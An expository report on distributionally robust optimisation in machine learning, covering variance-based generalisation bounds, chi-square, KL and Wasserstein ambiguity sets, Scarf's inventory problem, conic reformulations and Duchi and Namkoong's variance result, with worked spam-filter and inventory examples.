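# Distributionally robust optimisation in machine learning: variance-based bounds and robust training objectives

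## Learning from a sample and guarding against nearby distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a way of making decisions when the probability distribution behind the data is uncertain. The decision-maker considers a set of plausible distributions, rather than a single estimate, and chooses the decision whose expected loss is lowest under the worst distribution in the set. The method has roots in operations research, statistics and control theory. In machine learning, the decision is the choice of a model's parameters, and the loss is the model's error. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, showed that the worst case over a certain small set of distributions is very nearly the average error plus a multiple of its standard deviation. Work from 2018 to 2021 used larger sets to protect models against changes in the population.

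### Risk and the sample

Take a spam filter. Each data point X consists of an email and its true label, spam or not spam. The filter has adjustable parameters, written together as θ, and for each email it outputs a probability that the email is spam. A loss function ℓ(θ;X) scores the output. Here the loss is one minus the probability that the filter gave to the correct label, so a confident right answer costs 0 and a confident wrong one costs 1. The quantity that matters is the risk,

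R(θ) = E[ℓ(θ;X)],

which is the expected loss over the distribution P of all the emails the filter will meet. Nobody can compute the risk, because nobody has P. What the modeller has is a sample of n emails, ideally independent draws from P. The empirical distribution, written P̂_n, puts weight 1/n on each email in the sample, and the expected loss under it is simply the sample average. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the θ with the smallest sample average.

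If θ is chosen before seeing the data, the sample average is an unbiased estimate of the risk. ERM chooses θ after seeing the data, by minimising the sample average. The minimum tends to underestimate the chosen model's risk, because a model can have a low average by being good or by being lucky on these particular emails. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) note in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that several fields have their own name for the problem caused by optimising against an imperfect distribution, including "overfitting" in machine learning and the "optimizer's curse" in decision analysis.

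### Two filters with the same average

Suppose the sample holds 100 emails. Filter A gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 on every email, so its loss is always 0.2. Filter B outputs only 0 or 1 and is wrong on 20 emails, so its loss is 1 on those and 0 on the rest. Both filters have an average loss of 0.2, so ERM ranks them equally. But filter A's losses have zero variance, while filter B's have a variance of 0.16 (a standard deviation of 0.4).

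Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, explain why this matters by setting two classical inequalities side by side. Both apply to losses between 0 and 1 and to a model chosen in advance, and both limit how far the risk can exceed the sample average, with probability at least 1−δ. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

√(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

which is the same for every model. With 100 emails and δ = 0.05 it comes to 0.12. Bennett's inequality gives

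√(2V·ln(1/δ) / n) + ln(1/δ) / 3n,

where V is the true variance of the loss. If the variances in the sample were the true ones, the margin would be 0.11 for filter B and only 0.01 for filter A. The difference widens with more data, since the margin shrinks like 1/√n for filter B and like 1/n for filter A.

The true variance, like the risk, cannot be observed, so Maurer and Pontil prove a version that uses the sample variance instead, known as an empirical Bernstein bound. Its larger constants make it looser on a small sample. With 100 emails, the margin for filter B is about 0.20, which is wider than Hoeffding's. The empirical bound gives a smaller margin only when n is large or the variance is small.

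The case for preferring filter A on these grounds depends on having many candidate models. Maurer and Pontil acknowledge that the average of a high-variance model may overstate its risk just as easily as understate it, and if filters A and B were the only candidates, there would be no good reason to discard the high-variance one. With many candidates, however, minimisation selects models whose averages came out too low, and those are mostly models with high variance. Suppose filter A really does lose 0.2 on every email, and the modeller also has a thousand all-or-nothing filters, each wrong on a quarter of all emails, with independent errors. On a sample of 100, a typical one makes 25 errors, but the luckiest of the thousand will probably make about 12. ERM then selects that filter, with its average of 0.12, and the modeller ends up with a risk of 0.25 when 0.2 was available.

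### The worst case over a set

DRO replaces the sample average with a worst-case expectation. The modeller solves

minimise over θ the quantity sup { E_P[ℓ(θ;X)] : P in 𝒫 },

where 𝒫 is the ambiguity set, the set of distributions over which the worst case runs, and P now stands for any member of it. The inner problem takes θ as given and finds the distribution in 𝒫 under which the expected loss is largest. The outer problem finds the θ for which that largest value is smallest.

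The choice of 𝒫 determines what DRO guards against. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe DRO as lying between two older methods. If 𝒫 holds only the true distribution, the problem is ordinary stochastic optimisation, and if it holds only P̂_n, the problem is ERM. If 𝒫 holds every distribution on the possible outcomes, the problem becomes robust optimisation, which guards against the single worst outcome regardless of how likely it is. That would be nearly useless for a spam filter, since one hopelessly ambiguous email could determine the solution.

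One can also define 𝒫 by a few known facts, such as a mean and a variance. Kuhn and colleagues note that very different distributions can share the same mean and variance, so the set always includes some that plentiful data would rule out. One can instead define 𝒫 as a ball, the set of all distributions within some radius of a reference distribution, usually the empirical one. The modeller can then tune the radius.

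A ball needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are. A φ-divergence starts from a convex function φ with φ(1) = 0 and sets

D_φ(P‖Q) = ∫ φ(dP/dQ) dQ.

The ratio dP/dQ is the number of times more weight P gives to a point than Q does. When P and Q agree, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero. If Q is the empirical distribution and P gives weight p_i to the i-th email, the ratio is n·p_i and the integral reduces to an average, (1/n)·Σ φ(n·p_i). Two choices of φ recur:

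- Chi-square divergence: φ(t) = ½(t−1)².
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: φ(t) = t·log t − t + 1, which for a reweighted sample gives Σ p_i·log(n·p_i).

To see them at work, double the weight of the 20 emails that filter B got wrong, from 1/100 to 2/100 each, and cut the other 80 to 3/400 each so that the total stays at one. The chi-square divergence from the original sample is 0.125 and the KL divergence is about 0.105. The expected loss of filter B has doubled to 0.4, which happens to be the most it can reach anywhere in the chi-square ball of radius 0.125. The expected loss of filter A is still 0.2, and no reweighting of these emails will change it. So the robust risk,

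R_n(θ) = sup { E_P[ℓ(θ;X)] : D_φ(P‖P̂_n) ≤ radius },

separates two filters that the plain average could not.

Authors differ over whether to include the ½ in the chi-square divergence. Kuhn and colleagues omit it, and Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, scale all their divergences to match the version without it. Omitting the ½ doubles every divergence, so a ball of radius ρ/n in their convention has radius ρ/(2n) when the ½ is included. This report includes the ½ from here on and converts results from papers that omit it. One reason to include it is that the chi-square and KL divergences are then nearly equal for small departures. If the 20 emails gain 10 per cent in weight instead of 100, the chi-square divergence is 0.00125 and the KL divergence is 0.00122.

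### Reweighting points and moving them

For both of these divergences, φ(t) grows faster than linearly, so any distribution that puts any probability on an email outside the sample is infinitely far from P̂_n. Every distribution in the ball is therefore a reweighting of the emails in the sample. Some other φ-divergences, such as total variation, allow new points. For total variation, φ(t) = ½|t−1| grows only linearly, so distributions in the ball can put some probability on emails outside the sample unless the modeller forbids this, as much of the DRO literature does.

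Reweighting keeps the inner problem small, since the only unknowns are the n weights. It also limits the protection, because reweighting cannot add a new kind of fraud that appears in none of the sampled emails.

A Wasserstein ball can. Kuhn and colleagues explain the idea with two piles of sand. To turn one pile into the other, somebody has to carry sand from place to place, and the Wasserstein distance measures the cheapest way of doing so. Formally, with d(z,z′) as the distance between two data points and p ≥ 1,

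W_p(P,Q) = inf ( E[d(Z,Z′)^p] )^(1/p),

where the infimum runs over all ways of pairing a draw Z from P with a draw Z′ from Q. A small Wasserstein ball around the sample contains the distributions that result from altering the emails a little, for instance by changing a few words in each. Filter A is no longer safe. Its loss is constant on these 100 emails, but it may rise steeply just beside them. For p = 1 the worst case is at most the average loss plus the radius times the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the data. In some problems, logistic regression among them, this bound is exact. A Wasserstein ball thus penalises steepness, where a chi-square ball penalises spread.

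The two also differ in computational difficulty. Duchi and colleagues observe that the Wasserstein problem has convenient convex forms only under strict conditions on how the loss depends on the data point. For φ-divergences, the loss only has to be convex in the parameters.

### Why convexity matters

A function is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Any local minimum of a convex function is a global minimum, though more than one point may attain it, so an algorithm that keeps decreasing the function will not get stuck at a worse local minimum. Many standard losses are convex in θ when the model is linear, and an average of convex functions is convex, so ERM with these losses is a convex problem.

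Penalising the standard deviation directly can destroy convexity. Duchi and Namkoong give an example in which X takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 with equal probability and the loss is |θ − X|, which is convex in θ for each X. The standard deviation of the loss is about 0.75 at θ = 0, falls to 0.71 at θ = ±¼, rises to 1.41 at θ = ±2, and is flat beyond. Adding the mean does not necessarily restore convexity. The mean plus twice the standard deviation is 2.70 at θ = 0 but 2.66 at θ = ±¼, so the curve has a hump in the middle with a valley on each side. With one parameter, you can find the lowest point by plotting the curve, but with thousands there is in general no efficient way to be sure of finding it.

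The robust risk avoids the problem when the loss is convex in θ, which it is not for neural networks. For fixed weights on the sample, the weighted average loss is then also convex in θ. The robust risk is the largest of these weighted averages, and the maximum of convex functions is convex, so the robust risk is convex for any radius.

### Sampling error and a changed population

The radius of the ball around the sample should depend on why the modeller wants it. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, recommend shrinking the radius as ρ/n if the concern is risk under the distribution that produced the data, and holding it fixed if the concern is that the distribution will change.

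With the shrinking radius, Duchi and colleagues show that the expected losses over the ball form a confidence region for R(θ) for a given θ, and that its coverage becomes exact as n grows. For 95 per cent coverage, ρ is about 1.92. With 100 emails, the region for filter B then runs from 0.12 to 0.28, which matches the textbook interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the average. With 10,000 emails and the same average and variance, it would run from 0.192 to 0.208.

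This works because the range of expected losses over the distributions in the ball includes the true expected loss, even though the ball usually does not contain the true distribution. Real emails are practically unlimited in variety, so the true distribution gives weight to emails outside the sample, and its chi-square divergence from P̂_n is infinite however large n is.

Suppose a company installs filter B in a second office, where the kinds of email it gets wrong are twice as common. The expected loss there is 0.4, and more data from the first office will not reduce it. To cover this shift, the radius must stay at 0.125 or more as n grows. The robust risk then approaches the worst case over a ball around the true distribution, which is higher than R(θ) for any model whose loss varies. In exchange, the modeller gets a guarantee that the expected loss is no higher than that worst case under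 any distribution within the radius of the true one. One of the motivating cases in the 2018 paper is speech recognition that works badly for people with minority accents. Such speakers are few, so their errors barely affect the average loss, but the effect is larger under a distribution that gives these speakers more weight.

A fixed radius is much harder to choose than a shrinking one, which follows from the confidence level the modeller wants. Choosing a fixed radius means guessing how far a future population will differ from the present one, and the sample alone cannot determine that. Duchi and Namkoong offer heuristics, such as splitting the training data into deliberately dissimilar validation sets and testing candidate values on them, but they regard the right choice of φ and ρ as an important open question.

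## Before 2016: worst-case expectations and variance penalties as separate subjects

Duchi and Namkoong's result combines two ideas that developed in different fields. Operations researchers developed ways to compute the worst-case expectation over a set of distributions, usually for decisions such as how much stock to order. Learning theorists found that how far the average loss on a sample can fall below the risk depends on the variance of the loss.

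### Scarf's inventory problem

Bertsimas, Brugman and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with General Uncertainty Structure*, trace DRO to the economist Herbert Scarf, who published *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem* in 1957. In Scarf's problem, a shop has to order q units before it knows the demand D. Suppose it pays 2 for each unit, sells at 10 and throws away what is left. Scarf assumed that the shop knows only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of demand.

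Sales equal D minus the unmet demand (D−q)⁺, where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The expected profit therefore depends on the unknown distribution only through the expected unmet demand, and Scarf's bound on that is

E[(D−q)⁺] ≤ ½·( √(σ² + (q−μ)²) − (q−μ) ).

If demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the order is 115 units, the bound on expected unmet demand is exactly 5 units. Demand that is 90 with probability 0.8 and 140 with probability 0.2 reaches this bound. If demand were normal, the expected unmet demand would be only 2.6 units.

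No distribution can do worse, because the parabola (D−90)²/100 lies on or above (D−115)⁺ for every D, touching it at 90 and 140. The parabola's expectation is (20² + 10²)/100 = 5 under every distribution with this mean and standard deviation, so the expected unmet demand cannot exceed 5. This is an instance of duality. Instead of searching for the worst distribution, one can search for a function that never falls below the loss and whose expectation follows from the known facts, and choose the one with the lowest expectation. The later reformulations work the same way, with other functions in place of the parabola.

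An order of 115 also maximises the shop's worst-case profit, which is 720. A shop that assumed normal demand would order about 117. If demand really is normal, ordering 115 reduces the shop's expected profit of 744 by only about 0.24. The loss can be larger if the unit cost rises to 8 and the standard deviation to 60, because Scarf's rule is then to order nothing, whereas the normal model recommends about 50 units.

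With selling price s and unit cost k, the best worst-case profit is (s−k)·μ − σ·√(k(s−k)), provided this is positive. This is a mean minus a multiple of a standard deviation, the same form that Duchi and Namkoong obtained more than half a century later. However, σ is the standard deviation of demand, which the shop cannot influence, whereas the variance of a loss depends on the model. The multiple also depends on the selling price and unit cost rather than on sample size.

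### Balls around estimated frequencies

According to Bertsimas and colleagues, several decades of work on particular problems followed before more general methods appeared. One of these, in Ben-Tal and colleagues' *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities* (2013), builds its ambiguity set from data. It assumes a finite list of m scenarios whose probabilities are estimated from n observations. The set contains every vector of probabilities whose φ-divergence from the observed frequencies is at most a chosen radius. According to Balter and Pelsser's *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing*, the paper covers divergences including KL, chi-square, Hellinger and the Burg entropy, and derives the radius from the divergence's large-sample distribution. For 95 per cent confidence with the chi-square divergence, the radius is the 95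 per cent quantile of a chi-square distribution with m−1 degrees of freedom, divided by 2n. With ten scenarios and 100 observations, the radius is 0.085.

To compute the worst case over such a ball, Ben-Tal and colleagues use the conjugate of φ,

φ*(s) = sup { s·t − φ(t) : t ≥ 0 }.

By this definition, s·t is never more than φ(t) + φ*(s). Let t be the ratio of a scenario's new probability to its observed frequency, let s be (ℓ−η)/λ for some numbers η and λ > 0, and average over the scenarios. For every distribution P within radius r of the observed frequencies P̂, this gives

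E_P[ℓ] ≤ λ·r + η + λ·E_P̂[ φ*((ℓ−η)/λ) ].

Minimising the right-hand side over η and λ gives the worst-case expected loss. For the chi-square divergence, φ*(s) is s + s²/2 when s ≥ −1 and −½ otherwise. For example, filter B was wrong on 20 emails out of 100. At radius 0.125, setting η = 0.2 and λ = 0.8 makes the right-hand side 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4. The filter's expected loss therefore cannot exceed 0.4 under any distribution in the ball, and it equals 0.4 when the weight of the 20 errors is doubled.

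Because the right-hand side is itself a minimum, the modeller can minimise over θ, η and λ together instead of minimising a maximum over distributions. This is a single convex problem if the loss is convex in θ. Luo and Mehrotra (2018), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets*, report that for linear problems the result is tractable for most choices of φ. Duchi and Namkoong add that it is often a second-order cone problem, which has quadratic constraints and can be solved in polynomial time by standard solvers.

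### A standard form for ambiguity sets

By 2014 operations researchers had a collection of ambiguity sets, and each had its own reformulation. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Sim (2014), in *Distributionally Robust Convex Optimization*, proposed one form that covers many of them. The uncertain quantities form a vector z, and the modeller may add auxiliary random variables u. The ambiguity set contains every joint distribution of z and u that satisfies two kinds of condition:

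- Expectation constraints: E[Az + Bu] = b, for given matrices A and B and a given vector b.
- Confidence sets: for each i from 1 to I, the probability that (z,u) lies in a set C_i is between two given limits.

The largest set, C_I, is bounded and has probability one. Each C_i must be "conic representable", which means that linear inequalities or their generalisations to cones can describe it. Ordinary linear inequalities give boxes and other flat-faced shapes, second-order cones give ellipsoids, and semidefinite cones allow conditions on whole covariance matrices.

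The expectation constraints in this form are linear, but the auxiliary variables let it express limits on nonlinear quantities such as the variance. To limit the variance of D to at most σ², one adds a variable u and requires that u ≥ (D−μ)² with probability one, which is a confidence set, and that E[u] = σ², which is a linear expectation constraint. Limiting the variance to at most σ² gives the same worst case as fixing it at σ², as Scarf did, because the bound increases with the variance. Replacing (D−μ)² with |D−μ| gives a limit on the mean absolute deviation instead.

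According to Rahimian and Mehrotra, the form can express φ-divergence sets, known means, upper bounds on a covariance matrix, coefficients of variation, absolute deviations from the mean and higher moments. It also covers medians and other statistics that extreme values hardly affect. It cannot express symmetry, independence or a single peak, since each would require infinitely many constraints.

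### From infinitely many conditions to a few

The shop that orders 115 might instead know that demand is always between 0 and 200, has a mean of 100, and lies between 80 and 120 at least 90 per cent of the time. Then C₁ is [80, 120] and C₂ is [0, 200].

The function above the loss is now a straight line a + βD, lowered by some amount ν ≥ 0 for demand inside [80, 120]. Since demand lies there at least 90 per cent of the time, the expectation of this function is at most a + 100β − 0.9ν. By duality, the worst-case unmet demand is the minimum of that bound over all such functions that lie on or above (D−115)⁺. This minimum is 9.5, with a = 60, β = ⅛ and ν = 70. A distribution that puts probability 0.7 on 80, 0.2 on 120 and 0.1 on 200 attains it. Without the 90 per cent condition, the worst case would be 42.5, which occurs when demand is 0 or 200 with equal probability.

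Requiring the line to lie above the loss at every possible demand imposes infinitely many conditions. But the loss is convex and the line is straight, so the gap between them is smallest at an end of each interval. It is therefore enough to check four inequalities, for the line at 0 and 200 and for the lowered line at 80 and 120.

The general theorem has the same structure. For a decision x with loss v(x,z), the worst-case expectation is at most τ exactly when there are a vector β and numbers κ_i, ν_i ≥ 0 such that

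b·β + Σ_i ( p̄_i·κ_i − p̲_i·ν_i ) ≤ τ,

where p̲_i and p̄_i are the lower and upper limits on the probability of C_i, and such that for every possible (z,u)

(Az + Bu)·β + Σ (κ_i − ν_i) ≥ v(x,z),

where the second sum runs over the confidence sets that contain (z,u). For this equivalence, the ambiguity set also has to include a distribution that meets the probability limits with room to spare, wherever the two limits differ.

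The remaining difficulty is that the second sum depends on which confidence sets contain the outcome. If 30 confidence sets overlap freely, there may be up to 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion, and each needs its own version of the inequality. Wiesemann and colleagues avoid this with the nesting condition, which requires that any two confidence sets are disjoint or that one lies strictly inside the other. Thirty sets then divide the possible outcomes into only 30 regions, each consisting of one set minus the smaller sets inside it.

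These regions have holes, which would normally make it hard to check an inequality over them. For the shop, the outer region is [0, 80) together with (120, 200]. But if v is convex in z, the inequality is tightest on the outer boundary of C_i. The smaller sets lie strictly inside C_i and don't reach that boundary, so one can require the inequality over the whole of C_i, including the hole, without changing the answer.

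If two sets share part of their boundary, filling in the hole can discard information. Suppose the shop knows only the range and mean of demand, and that demand is 50 or less at most 10 per cent of the time. The true worst case is 31.2 units of unmet demand. But the interval [0, 50] shares the endpoint 0 with [0, 200], and filling in the hole gives 42.5, the same figure as without the extra fact. Bertsimas and colleagues remove this restriction for confidence sets defined by linear inequalities, by cutting each region into convex pieces instead of filling it in. In one of their tests, a firm chooses among 12 projects with uncertain discount rates, and the extra facts concern the chance that several rates are low together. Using these facts improved the worst-case present value by about 1 per cent but did not change the firm's best choice of projects.

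Checking every corner of a confidence set is impractical in many dimensions, since a box in 50 dimensions has 2⁵⁰ corners. Wiesemann and colleagues assume that the loss is the largest of K functions, each linear in z apart from a constant. Each requirement then becomes an upper limit on the maximum of a linear function over C_i. By duality again, that maximum equals the minimum of another conic problem, so the limit holds if any feasible point of that problem has a value below it. The solver therefore only has to find suitable multipliers, two per coordinate for a box. The whole problem becomes one conic programme with I × K blocks, one for each pair of confidence set and linear piece, and its size grows polynomially with the number of sets, pieces and dimensions.

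The assumption about the loss suits inventory problems and the hinge loss in classification, which is the larger of zero and a linear function. It excludes the squared and logistic losses, except by approximation. A more basic difference from machine learning is that the guarantee depends on facts supplied by the modeller, not on a sample. If the mean is 100 and the 90 per cent figure is right, the worst case is valid, but the theorem does not account for the error in a mean estimated from 50 past orders. This approach is an advantage where experts or regulation supply such facts, but a spam filter has plenty of emails and hardly any such facts.

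### A variance that the modeller can observe

Learning theorists had the sample and wanted to know how much it could mislead them. The empirical Bernstein bound, in the form that Maurer and Pontil proved in 2009, applies to losses between 0 and 1 and a model chosen in advance. With probability at least 1−δ,

R(θ) ≤ sample average + √( 2V_n·ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7·ln(2/δ) / (3(n−1)),

where V_n is the sample variance. Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári had already proved a similar bound, with slightly larger constants, while studying how to choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs.

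To prove the bound, Maurer and Pontil first show that the true standard deviation exceeds the sample one by at most √(2·ln(1/δ)/(n−1)), with probability at least 1−δ. They then put this upper limit into Bennett's inequality, which needs the true variance. Either step may fail, so each gets half of the allowed failure probability, which turns ln(1/δ) into ln(2/δ). The error in the standard deviation adds 2 to the ⅓ already in Bennett's last term, giving 7/3. Little room remains to tighten the bound. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) cites a refinement by Gao and Zhou that only replaces n−1 with n in the last term.

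With 100 emails, the empirical Bernstein bound was looser than Hoeffding's for filter B. With 10,000 emails and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's margin is 0.0122 for every filter. The empirical Bernstein margin is 0.0117 for filter B, whose loss is noisy, and 0.0009 for filter A, whose loss never varies. The empirical Bernstein bound therefore improves on Hoeffding's mainly for models with low variance.

Choosing among N models requires the bound to hold for all of them at once, which changes ln(2/δ) to ln(2N/δ). For infinitely many models, Maurer and Pontil replace N with a covering number, which is roughly the number of models needed to approximate every other model's losses on any 2n points to within 1/n.

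### Sample variance penalisation

If the bound holds for every candidate, it is natural to choose the model for which the bound is lowest. Maurer and Pontil call this sample variance penalisation. It selects the θ that minimises

sample average + c·√(V_n/n),

where c ≥ 0 is a constant that the modeller sets, and c = 0 gives ERM.

In the earlier choice between filter A, which always loses 0.2, and a thousand all-or-nothing filters, ERM selected a lucky one with about 12 errors in 100. For 1,001 models and δ = 0.05, the bound gives c = 4.6. With the variance penalty, the lucky filter scores 0.12 + 0.15 = 0.27, while filter A scores 0.20 because its loss is constant. One of the thousand would need 7 errors or fewer to beat filter A, and the chance of that is about 0.3 per cent.

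The general guarantee compares the selected model θ̂ with any fixed model θ*. For a suitable c, with probability at least 1−δ,

R(θ̂) − R(θ*) ≤ √( 32·V(θ*)·L / n ) + 22·L / (n−1).

Here V(θ*) is the true variance of the loss of θ*, and L is the logarithm of the product of 3/δ and ten times the covering number. The bound contains the variance of θ* rather than that of θ̂ because θ̂ minimises the penalised average, so its penalised average is at most that of θ*. The penalised average of θ* is close to its true value, since θ* does not depend on the sample. If some model with the lowest possible risk also has zero variance, the excess risk falls like 1/n, up to a logarithmic factor. The proof holds without assuming that the loss is convex.

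The theorem is informative about rates but not about particular samples. With fewer than about 150 data points, the last term is above 1 even for two candidate models and δ = 0.05, so the theorem gives no useful bound on a loss between 0 and 1.

Maurer and Pontil also construct a problem with two models in which ERM cannot match the 1/n rate. One model always loses ½. The other loses 0 or 1 at random with a mean of ½ + ε, so it is slightly worse. ERM selects the worse model whenever that model's sample average falls below ½. With 10,000 points and ε = 0.005, this happens about 16 per cent of the time. The probability stays about the same for other sample sizes if ε is 0.5/√n, so ERM's expected excess loss remains of order 1/√n. With c = 2.5, the penalised rule selects the worse model in only about one in 4,000 samples.

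That example favours the penalty, and Maurer and Pontil call it "very artificial". If the random model instead has a mean of ½ − ε, the noisier model is the better one. With the same numbers, ERM is still wrong about 16 per cent of the time, but the penalised rule is wrong about 93 per cent of the time. Maurer and Pontil recognise that their method does worse than ERM if better models have higher variance, but they consider this "a somewhat unnatural situation". They argue that when noise comes from many independent sources, the loss of a good model should stay close to its mean. That is plausible for some measurement problems. It is less plausible for a classifier that is right on most inputs and badly wrong on a rare type, because such a classifier may have both the lowest average loss and a high variance.

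Their experiment has 500 models. Each model's loss is either a−b or a+b with equal probability, where a is drawn at random from between ¼ and ¾, and b from between 0 and ¼. Over 10,000 random problems of this kind and samples of 10 to 500 points, penalisation with c = 2.5 gave a lower average risk than ERM. They note that the advantage was consistent but small compared with the risk of the best model, which was around ¼. A model's mean and variance are unrelated in this design, so the experiment tests neither the favourable case nor the unfavourable one.

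### Why the penalty is not convex

Choosing among 500 models only requires computing 500 scores, but choosing a θ with thousands of components requires an optimisation algorithm. Maurer and Pontil had no efficient one, and they describe this as perhaps the most pressing issue their paper leaves open. The penalised objective is hard to minimise because it is often non-convex even when the plain average is convex.

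Recall the loss |θ − X|, with X uniform on −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, whose standard deviation has a local peak at θ = 0. The variance is

Var = E[(θ−X)²] − (E|θ−X|)²,

and the second term is the square of a convex function with a minus sign in front. For θ between 0 and 1, the mean loss is (6+θ)/5 and the variance works out as (24θ² − 12θ + 14)/25. The peak comes from the mean loss, which has a kink at θ = 0 that points down. The minus sign turns it upwards.

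Weights give a more general explanation. Consider the mean plus k standard deviations. At any θ where the losses ℓ_i are smooth, the slope of this objective equals the slope of a weighted average of the losses, with weights

w_i = (1/n)·( 1 + k·(ℓ_i − mean) / standard deviation ).

The penalty gives extra weight to points with above-average losses and less to points with below-average losses. A loss more than 1/k standard deviations below the mean gets a negative weight, and a convex function times a negative number is concave. At θ = 0 in the example, the five losses are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2. With k = 2, the point X = 0 has a weight of −0.44. Close to θ = 0, the slopes from the other four points cancel, leaving −0.44·|θ|, an upside-down V. A worst case over distributions can serve as a convex substitute for the penalty because probabilities cannot be negative.

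In this example the peak disappears from the objective when k is below 0.62. Sample variance penalisation has k = c/√n, so with c = 2.5 and the data spread evenly over the five values, 20 points are enough to make the objective convex. A larger sample does not solve this problem for every model. If a filter is wrong on 99 emails out of 100, its loss on the remaining email is about ten standard deviations below its mean loss. With c = 2.5 and a sample of 100, a weight turns negative at four standard deviations below the mean. Nobody would choose that filter, but an algorithm searching over thousands of parameters is not guaranteed to avoid similar ones.

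### Owen's empirical likelihood

Statisticians already had a method that reweighted the sample with weights that are never negative. Art Owen introduced empirical likelihood in 1988 as a way to build confidence intervals without assuming a family of distributions such as the normal. Give the i-th data point a probability p_i, with the probabilities adding up to one. The likelihood of the sample is the product of the p_i, and it is highest when every p_i is 1/n. To judge a candidate value m for the mean, Owen takes the reweighting that has mean m and the highest likelihood, and computes how much likelihood it loses compared with equal weights. The confidence interval contains every m for which

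−Σ log(n·p_i) ≤ 1.92

for some reweighting with that mean. Owen proved that for large n this interval contains the true mean with a probability of 95 per cent. The constant is half of 3.84, the 95 per cent quantile of the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom.

Dividing both sides by n turns the left-hand side into a φ-divergence with φ(t) = −log t + t − 1, the Burg entropy from Ben-Tal and colleagues' list. The interval is therefore the range of means over a ball of radius 1.92/n around the sample, and its upper end is a robust risk whose radius shrinks as n grows. For filter B, with 20 errors in 100 emails, Owen's interval runs from 0.130 to 0.285. The chi-square ball with the same ρ gives 0.122 to 0.278. Owen's interval extends further above the observed rate of 0.20 than below it, which suits an error rate that cannot fall below zero.

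Ben-Tal and colleagues needed a radius of 0.085 for ten scenarios and 100 observations, while Owen's is 0.019. Ben-Tal and colleagues require the ball to contain the whole vector of true probabilities, so their radius grows with the number of scenarios. Owen requires only that the range of means contain the true mean. Because the mean is a single number, one degree of freedom is enough however many different data points there are.

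Owen's theorem applies to a quantity fixed before anyone sees the data, such as the expected loss of a given filter. Training a model this way would mean minimising the upper end of the interval over θ, and the guarantee would then have to hold for a θ chosen using the same data.

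## 2016: the worst case over a chi-square ball is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation

Duchi and Namkoong showed that the robust risk over a chi-square ball of radius ρ/n is, for most models,

R_n(θ) = sample average + √( 2ρ·Var_n(θ) / n ),

where Var_n(θ) is the variance of the model's losses in the sample. Apart from a factor of n/(n−1) in the variance, this is the objective that Maurer and Pontil could not minimise efficiently, with their constant c equal to √(2ρ). The formula is exact when no loss lies too far below the average. Otherwise it overstates the robust risk, by an amount of order 1/n at most.

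### From weights to a standard deviation

Fix θ and write ℓ_1, …, ℓ_n for its losses on the sample, ℓ̄ for their average and s for their standard deviation (dividing by n). Every distribution in the ball is a set of weights p_i on the n data points. Write each weight as p_i = 1/n + u_i, so that u_i is the change from equal weighting. The changes have to meet three conditions:

- The weights add up to one, so Σ u_i = 0.
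- The distribution lies in the ball. Its chi-square divergence from the sample is (n/2)·Σ u_i², so Σ u_i² ≤ 2ρ/n².
- No weight is negative, so u_i ≥ −1/n.

The expected loss under the new weights is ℓ̄ + Σ u_i·ℓ_i. Since the u_i add up to zero, subtracting ℓ̄ from every loss in the sum changes nothing, and the expected loss is

ℓ̄ + Σ u_i·(ℓ_i − ℓ̄).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most the square root of Σ u_i² times the square root of Σ (ℓ_i − ℓ̄)². The first root is at most √(2ρ)/n by the second condition, and the other is √n·s by the definition of s. Their product is at most √(2ρs²/n), so no distribution in the ball has an expected loss above ℓ̄ + √(2ρs²/n).

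Equality requires the u_i to be proportional to the deviations ℓ_i − ℓ̄ and to use up the whole radius. That leaves only one candidate for the worst distribution:

p_i = (1/n)·( 1 + k·(ℓ_i − ℓ̄)/s ), with k = √(2ρ/n).

A point whose loss is one standard deviation above the average gains a fraction k of its weight, and a point one standard deviation below loses the same fraction. The same weights gave the slope of the penalised average, where some of them could be negative. The third condition forbids negative weights here, so the candidate is a probability distribution, and the formula is exact, if and only if no loss lies more than 1/k = √(n/2ρ) standard deviations below the average.

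For ρ = 1.92, which gives 95 per cent coverage, this limit is about 5 standard deviations with 100 data points and 51 with 10,000. The penalty is then 1.96·s/√n, or 1.96 standard errors, which is why the chi-square interval for filter B matched the textbook one.

### Ten losses and a growing radius

Suppose the spam filter's loss is now the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the correct label. On eight emails out of ten this probability is 0.82, which gives a loss of 0.2, and on the other two it is 0.30, which gives a loss of 1.2. The average loss is 0.4 and the standard deviation is also 0.4.

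With ρ = 1, k is 0.447. The small losses are half a standard deviation below the average, so each of their weights falls from 0.1 to 0.1·(1 − 0.224), or about 0.078. The large losses are two standard deviations above it, so each of their weights rises to about 0.189. The expected loss under these weights is 0.579, which equals 0.4 + √(2·0.16/10).

| ρ | Weight on each small loss | Weight on each large loss | Robust risk | Formula |
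|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.078 | 0.189 | 0.579 | 0.579 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.300 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.500 | 1.200 | 1.200 |
| 45 | 0 | 0.500 | 1.200 | 1.600 |

At ρ = 20 the two large losses have all the weight, so the robust risk stops rising, but the formula continues to rise. At ρ = 45 it gives 1.6, which would require a weight of −0.05 on each small loss and 0.7 on each large one. At that radius the ball contains every distribution on the ten emails, because putting all the weight on a single email gives a divergence of 45/10.

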